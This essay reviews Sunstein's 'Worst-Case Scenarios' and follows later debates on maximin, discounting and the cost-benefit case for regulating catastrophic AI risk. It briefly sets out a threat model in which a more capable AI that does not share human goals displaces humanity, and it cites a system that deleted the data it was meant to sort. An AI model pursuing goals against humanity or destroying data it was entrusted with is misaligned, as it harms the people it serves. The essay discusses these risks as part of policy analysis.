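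Keeping the two questions apart is sensible, because a single rate can't measure both the return on investments and the claims of people in 2100. But officials then have a number for the first and only a principle for the second, and the number is easier to act on. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) offers philosophers another option, a small discount on future welfare to allow for outcomes that the planner's model leaves out. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an event that cancelled the benefit, a benefit a century away would keep about 90 per cent of its value, compared with about 5 per cent at the 3 per cent rate for money.

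### The reviews

Most short notices were favourable. The Harvard Law Review's *Recent Publications* column recommended the book's framework to citizens and government leaders, and noted that Sunstein admits cost-benefit analysis may be insufficient where willingness to pay depends on wealth. The Baltimore Sun called the book important and timely. Michael Skapinker of the Financial Times thought Sunstein was at his best on the costs and benefits of protection, which many people weigh implicitly even if they find the calculation cold. A military reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly disliked almost everything about the book and thought planners would learn little from it about preventing nuclear or biological terrorism.

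Jeremy Waldron's essay in the London Review of Books is the most substantial review. He praised Sunstein's explanations of difficult theory but called willingness to pay a "hopelessly flawed" measure of loss, since poor people offer less simply because they have less. Someone without $100,000 can't spend it to avoid a 10 per cent chance of dying of cancer, so the method values that person's life at under $1 million. He also found the book's treatment of justice between persons and nations "perfunctory or, at best, sporadic".

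Sunstein's best reply to the first objection is his Paretoville argument that a poor person gains nothing from having to buy protection at a rich person's price. American practice also avoids the result Waldron describes, because federal agencies use one figure for everybody (Sunstein 2023, *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*). That treats deaths equally, but some poor people may pay more for safety than they would choose to.

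Neither reply helps with climate change, where the people at risk are often not the ones who would pay for prevention. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007) had raised this kind of objection before the book came out, in *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, their reply to the article on welfare. They argued that most public policy involves shared goods and harm to third parties, both of which Paretoville lacks. They also asked why people who breathe dirty air should have to pay to stop the pollution, when officials could equally ask what polluters would pay to continue. The theory does not settle who should pay whom, and the answers of Sunstein's own students suggest that this choice can double the price.

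Sunstein (2007) replied in *On Fairy Tales* that a simplified case helps people see where reality differs from it. He cited *Worst-Case Scenarios* as a defence of using cost-benefit figures only as information about welfare, and added that it would be "silly" to set climate policy by adding up the world's willingness to pay. He thereby concedes much of Waldron's point. He concedes more in the book, where he compares greenhouse emissions to a tort (a wrong for which whoever caused it owes damages) and accepts that Americans may have a special obligation to those they harm. But Waldron is right that the book doesn't work out what Americans owe.

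The economist Tyler Cowen recommended Sunstein's book on the blog Marginal Revolution as the most accessible account of the subject, but wanted more on how well governments can handle these problems. In a related complaint, Publishers Weekly found it odd that Sunstein didn't examine the science and politics of John Graham, the Bush administration's leading advocate of cost-benefit analysis (who also endorsed the book for its publisher). The book's best evidence that governments can handle such problems is the Montreal Protocol, which they negotiated and largely carried out. On the American estimates, though, it was an unusually easy case, with benefits about 170 times the costs.

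Durodié's review in Times Higher Education, *Between Iraq and a hard place* (2008), welcomed the book's debunking of myths but accused Sunstein of looking for a technical tool to settle political arguments. Durodié wrote that the decision to invade Iraq also involved principles such as state sovereignty, which no calculation of risks can defend. This is fair, although Sunstein never claims that the figures settle everything. Durodié argues that societies obsess about worst cases when they lack confidence. He draws on Sunstein's memory of his mother, who used to ask him when he worried what was the worst that could happen, and whose confidence Sunstein found contagious. This explanation fits terrorism better than climate change. A general loss of confidence should have made Americans anxious about both, but the book starts from the observation that they largely ignored climate change.

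City Journal complained that the framework raises more questions than it answers. It argued that a president can't use it to decide whether to invade Pakistan to secure its nuclear weapons, or whether to spend $50 billion restoring barrier islands against hurricanes, because nobody knows the risks. This is hard to dispute for Pakistan. For the islands, officials can at least use Sunstein's method to identify what they need to find out. At $6 million a life, spending $50 billion is justified if the work prevents about 8,300 expected deaths, or fewer deaths and enough flood damage to make up the difference. Engineers can roughly estimate both.

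### The 2009 nomination

In January 2009 Barack Obama chose Sunstein to head the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Business groups were generally pleased. The Center for Progressive Reform, a network of scholars who favour stronger regulation, published a long critique, *Reinvigorating Protection of Health, Safety, and the Environment* (Applegate, Glicksman and colleagues, 2009). Applegate and colleagues wanted to end the office's centralized review of regulations and to abolish cost-benefit analysis as a form of review except where Congress had clearly required it. They expected Sunstein to be "more of the same".

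Their best evidence was Sunstein's own study of the arsenic rule. He had found that, under reasonable assumptions, its yearly benefits could range from $13 million to $3.4 billion, with the costs somewhere in between. He concluded that such an analysis "cannot resolve the ultimate judgment, but it can certainly inform it". A range that wide does show officials which assumptions matter. But Sunstein had also defended cost-benefit analysis as a check on interest groups, and it does little to restrain them if it can support either side. He had described how lawyers for water companies or environmentalists could attack almost any figure the agency chose.

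Applegate and colleagues also attacked Sunstein's proposal to count the years of life that a regulation saves instead of the number of lives. Under that rule, saving a person with 40 years left counts for eight times as much as saving a person with five. Critics called this the "senior death discount" and thought it discriminated against the old. Sunstein answered that every old person was once young, and that counting lives equally puts a much higher price on each year of an older person's life.

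Sunstein and his critics disagreed about precaution less than they seemed to. The critics defended a version of the precautionary principle under which regulators consider costs and substitute risks and can change course as they learn more, so Sunstein's argument against the strong form hardly applies to it. But the critics exaggerated when they suggested that almost every suspected threat proves worse on further research. In 2000, for instance, American health officials removed the sweetener saccharin from their list of suspected carcinogens.

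The critics' objection to discounting was more serious. Sunstein had suggested that the present generation could make up for climate damage by saving and investing more for its successors. The critics replied that no sum of money would compensate people for a world almost without drinkable water or working ecosystems. A lower discount rate wouldn't answer this objection, which is about whether money can replace such things at all. Sunstein and Rowell had already recognised a practical difficulty as well. White House guidance recommended that agencies discount future benefits, but nothing ensured that anyone would set aside the compensation.

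## From the book to AI and existential-risk policy, 2009 to 2026

The Senate confirmed Sunstein in September 2009, and he ran the regulatory review office until 2012. In *Maximin* (2020), he returned to the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He called it "a terrible idea" as a general rule for regulation because it would probably leave people worse off. American regulators had never formally adopted it, but he thought they might turn to it for climate change or new technologies, where they could not do a standard cost-benefit analysis.

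### When maximin is attractive

The article gives four conditions under which the rule is attractive all the same:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may be worth the cost in terms of expected value.
- The probabilities may have "fat tails", which make extreme outcomes unusually likely.
- Officials face Knightian uncertainty.

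If a worst case is likely enough or bad enough to justify the cost of removing it, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis will show this, so officials don't need maximin. The mildest version of the book's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle already included this point, and the strongest version covered Knightian uncertainty, but the condition about fat tails is an addition.

Sunstein describes fat tails as making very bad outcomes more probable than merely bad ones. In the usual, weaker sense of the term, extreme outcomes are still rarer than moderate ones but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from share prices. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, but a bell curve with the same average and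 spread would produce a largest rise of about 16 per cent.

The same question arises for the climate. The UN's climate panel has estimated a 90 per cent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than 5 °C. Under a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about 6 °C, but with a fat tail the chance of more than 10 °C is above 1 per cent. Nobody knows which curve is right. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins answers that extinction limits the loss, but admits that the result then depends heavily on where analysts set that limit.

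Sunstein qualifies the conditions about fat tails and Knightian uncertainty by noting that removing a danger may also remove very large gains. Some technologies offer what he calls "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs whose probability is low or unknown. Miracles may mirror worst cases, so an official who gives weight to an unlikely disaster has a similar reason to give weight to an unlikely cure for cancer.

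The symmetry is imperfect, though. If a government delays a technology, people lose its benefits while they wait, but the miracle usually remains possible later, whereas extinction is permanent. Sunstein's own principle for irreversible harm would therefore seem to favour some delay, unless the technology might also prevent another catastrophe.

His book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) is more favorable to maximin than the 2020 article. It argues that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since both works reserve the rule for special circumstances.

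### What Sunstein says about AI

*Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein 2024) mentions AI by name. It cites *Irreversible and Catastrophic* and *Maximin*, but not *Worst-Case Scenarios* or *Averting Catastrophe*, though much of its argument is the one Sunstein made in 2006 and 2007. He still uses Elster's remark about Norway, now to illustrate what Knight meant by uncertainty, and still asks how much worse the worst case is and what a government loses by avoiding it. He now replies to Friedman's point that choices reveal probabilities by saying that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but still face real uncertainty.

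AI is only one of the article's examples. Sunstein reports that "some people appear to think" AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including extinction, and cites a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. He doesn't say whether he agrees. He asks whether the chance of "horrific harm" from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. He also won't infer that AI will be harmless because earlier inventions did no horrific harm. John Maynard Keynes had criticised that kind of reasoning in the 1930s. But Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

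For some decisions Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which needs only a range of values. If certain uses of AI cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning them would be a mistake wherever in that range the benefits fall. The method fails if the costs might be anything from zero to human extinction and the benefits anything from zero to $2 trillion.

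In the same article, Sunstein partly accepts economists' objection that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. He still rejects it where officials know nothing about the probabilities. But if they know that a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, he grants that the objection could succeed, because an unqualified maximin rule could require them to remove the danger at any price. He also pays more attention to best cases, citing work by Arden Rowell, his co-author on discounting. In one example, a new technology will bring either a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, officials would ban it, but Sunstein suggests that they might instead choose the option with the best possible outcome.

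His conclusion is more cautious than these examples suggest. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he lists AI among the possible cases. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions: "well, so be it". This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, in which a society faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and ruins itself by paying to remove them. He also doesn't argue that waiting would be imprudent for AI, which is what the two sides in the policy debate dispute. He remarks that two examples other writers had offered as good cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look "badly out of date".

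In 2025 Sunstein published two books on AI. *Imperfect Oracle* is about its strengths and limits, and he wrote *Algorithmic Harm* with a co-author. That October he and Tyler Cowen discussed free-speech rights for AIs and trials run by AI, among other topics, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025).

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to regulate AI

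*Worst-Case Scenarios* had at least one early reader in AI safety. In 2013 a researcher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started a thread on the forum LessWrong called *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* The researcher later listed the book in the thread as worthwhile for anyone who cares about the subject. *AI Ethics: Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful?*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's wider criticism of precaution to AI. It repeats his suspicion that supporters of the principle wrongly assume natural things are safer than new ones. That assumption may explain some fear of AI, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken.

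In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger case against regulation in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Extinction caused by AI would be unprecedented, so in their view history offers no basis for estimating its probability, and a government that restricts AI because of such an estimate burdens people for a reason it can't justify to them.

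The law professor Matthew Tokson replied that governments often act on risks they can't measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he argues that when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should follow maximin and regulate it without waiting for better figures. He attributes this approach to a widely held view among scholars of regulation and does not name Sunstein.

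Tokson also argues that the estimates have a basis. Forecasters can split extinction by AI into three steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, it doesn't share human goals, and it displaces humanity. Each step has precedents. AI had already outperformed people at chess and Go, and one system meant to sort data quickly had deleted the data instead. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Forecasters can multiply the probabilities of the three steps to estimate the probability of extinction by AI.

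This is a reasonable way to make a rough estimate, but the errors multiply too. If each of the three probabilities is three times too high, the result is 27 times too high. Expert surveys don't settle the matter either. Tokson cites one in which a majority put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10 per cent or more. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a 2022 survey in which the median answer was 5 per cent, and note that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor would need a figure far below 5 per cent to make the risk negligible, and they can't produce one if the probability is unknowable.

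Maximin is the weaker part of Tokson's argument. Strictly applied, the rule compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. A safety law that makes extinction less likely but still possible leaves the worst outcome unchanged, so maximin gives no reason to pass it. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, which no available policy can rule out. Tokson needs the ordinary argument that a substantial reduction in a very large risk is worth a moderate cost, and his estimates support that without maximin.

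Tokson wrote in September 2024 in support of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month, and in 2025 signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Tokson's description of AI as "sharply limited" in its general abilities is also out of date, since models have become much more capable.

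Narayanan and Kapoor take a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and reject the idea that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. If they are right, extinction fails Gardiner's test that a worst case must be a realistic possibility. But their position is a judgement about what is likely, so it needs evidence as much as Tokson's estimates do.

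*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, opposes regulation on more practical grounds. Its summary, which does not mention Sunstein, argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable. It adds that a country that restricted its own research might give rogue states an advantage, and that an international ban would fail because nobody could verify what foreign laboratories were doing. The chapter recommends subsidizing AI that poses no existential threat.

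The argument about rogue states is the most serious, because it identifies a substitute risk. It is a stronger objection to research bans than to a duty to test models before release, which would reduce a country's lead much less. The claim that the risks were not imminent dates from 2022 and would need a new defence now.

### Catastrophes in federal cost-benefit analysis

Even officials who want to act must justify new rules under Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, which Sunstein calls the "Economic Constitution of the United States". The 2003 version suggests agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warns that delay has costs too. Phillips-Robins proposed adding a discussion of catastrophic and existential risks to the circular. A separate executive order would have required agencies to send an annual plan for such risks to the office Sunstein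 had headed.

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to use numbers even here, and rejects the idea that some probabilities are unknowable for practical purposes. A government can't decline to have a policy on AI the way a person can decline a bet about Norway in the year 3000, because whatever it does, including nothing, is a bet on the costs and benefits. Limiting precaution to plausible threats doesn't remove the need for probabilities, because officials need them to decide which threats are plausible. The paper credits Sunstein with the point that the precautionary principle can't show whether it is riskier to build AI or to refrain, but its text does not mention the 2007 book.

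The argument is right that officials can't avoid judging likelihood, but their judgements may still be poor, and Phillips-Robins accepts that the figures may mislead. Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. By that estimate, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction justifies spending $600 million, and such a chance is easy to allege. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should consider a claim less probable the more extravagant it is, and that they should also have a convincing argument in words. This is sensible, but officials may then dismiss a real danger because it sounds outlandish, which is the neglect Sunstein complained of.

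The Biden administration published a draft revision of the circular in 2023. Under the draft, agencies were to include global effects and look far enough ahead to cover all important costs and benefits. In its comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) supported both changes and suggested a small amendment to the second, to help regulators identify existential risks that their own rules might create.

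The final version, issued in November 2023, lowered the standard discount rate to 2 per cent. If the value of a statistical life is $8 million, preventing a death a century from now is worth about $1.1 million today at that rate, compared with about $9,200 at the earlier upper rate of 7 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text.

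### How much prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley argue that the ordinary method already justifies spending much more, even at the 7 per cent rate. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They mostly rely on the philosopher Toby Ord for the risks over the next century, which he put at 5 per cent for nuclear war, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 10 per cent for AI. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

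They then list precautions such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, it would save

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 expected lives.

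At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the sum to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious and also give a result based on what they regard as better ones:

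| | Cautious | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk, percentage points | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

The mildest version of Sunstein's catastrophic principle calls for this calculation, which includes no premium for the collapse of society. Shulman and Thornley name Posner's 2004 book on catastrophes as a precedent. They cite two of Sunstein's later works, but not *Worst-Case Scenarios*.

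The result depends most on how far the package would reduce the risk, and there is little evidence on that. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. On their cautious assumptions, one in about 1,600 would be enough to cover the cost. A reduction of one in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, is modest if Ord's estimates are right, because it is only about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk is a tenth of his estimate, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is ambitious even on Ord's estimates, since the package would have to remove over a quarter of the risk from all three sources within a decade.

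AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but very little of the budget. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which on the cautious assumptions would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could still accept this spending, provided the research has some chance of working. The same argument gives much weaker support for restricting AI, because restriction would also give up the gains that Sunstein worries about losing.

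The case for pandemic precautions doesn't depend on Ord's estimates. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and the world has had roughly one pandemic of that severity in a century, which implies about a 1 per cent chance each year. Reducing that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also advise against asking governments to act mainly for people who might live in the distant future. If the loss of those lives counted as overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice now would be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that reasoned this way might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley would instead have governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and add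 projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation only as far as citizens are willing to pay.
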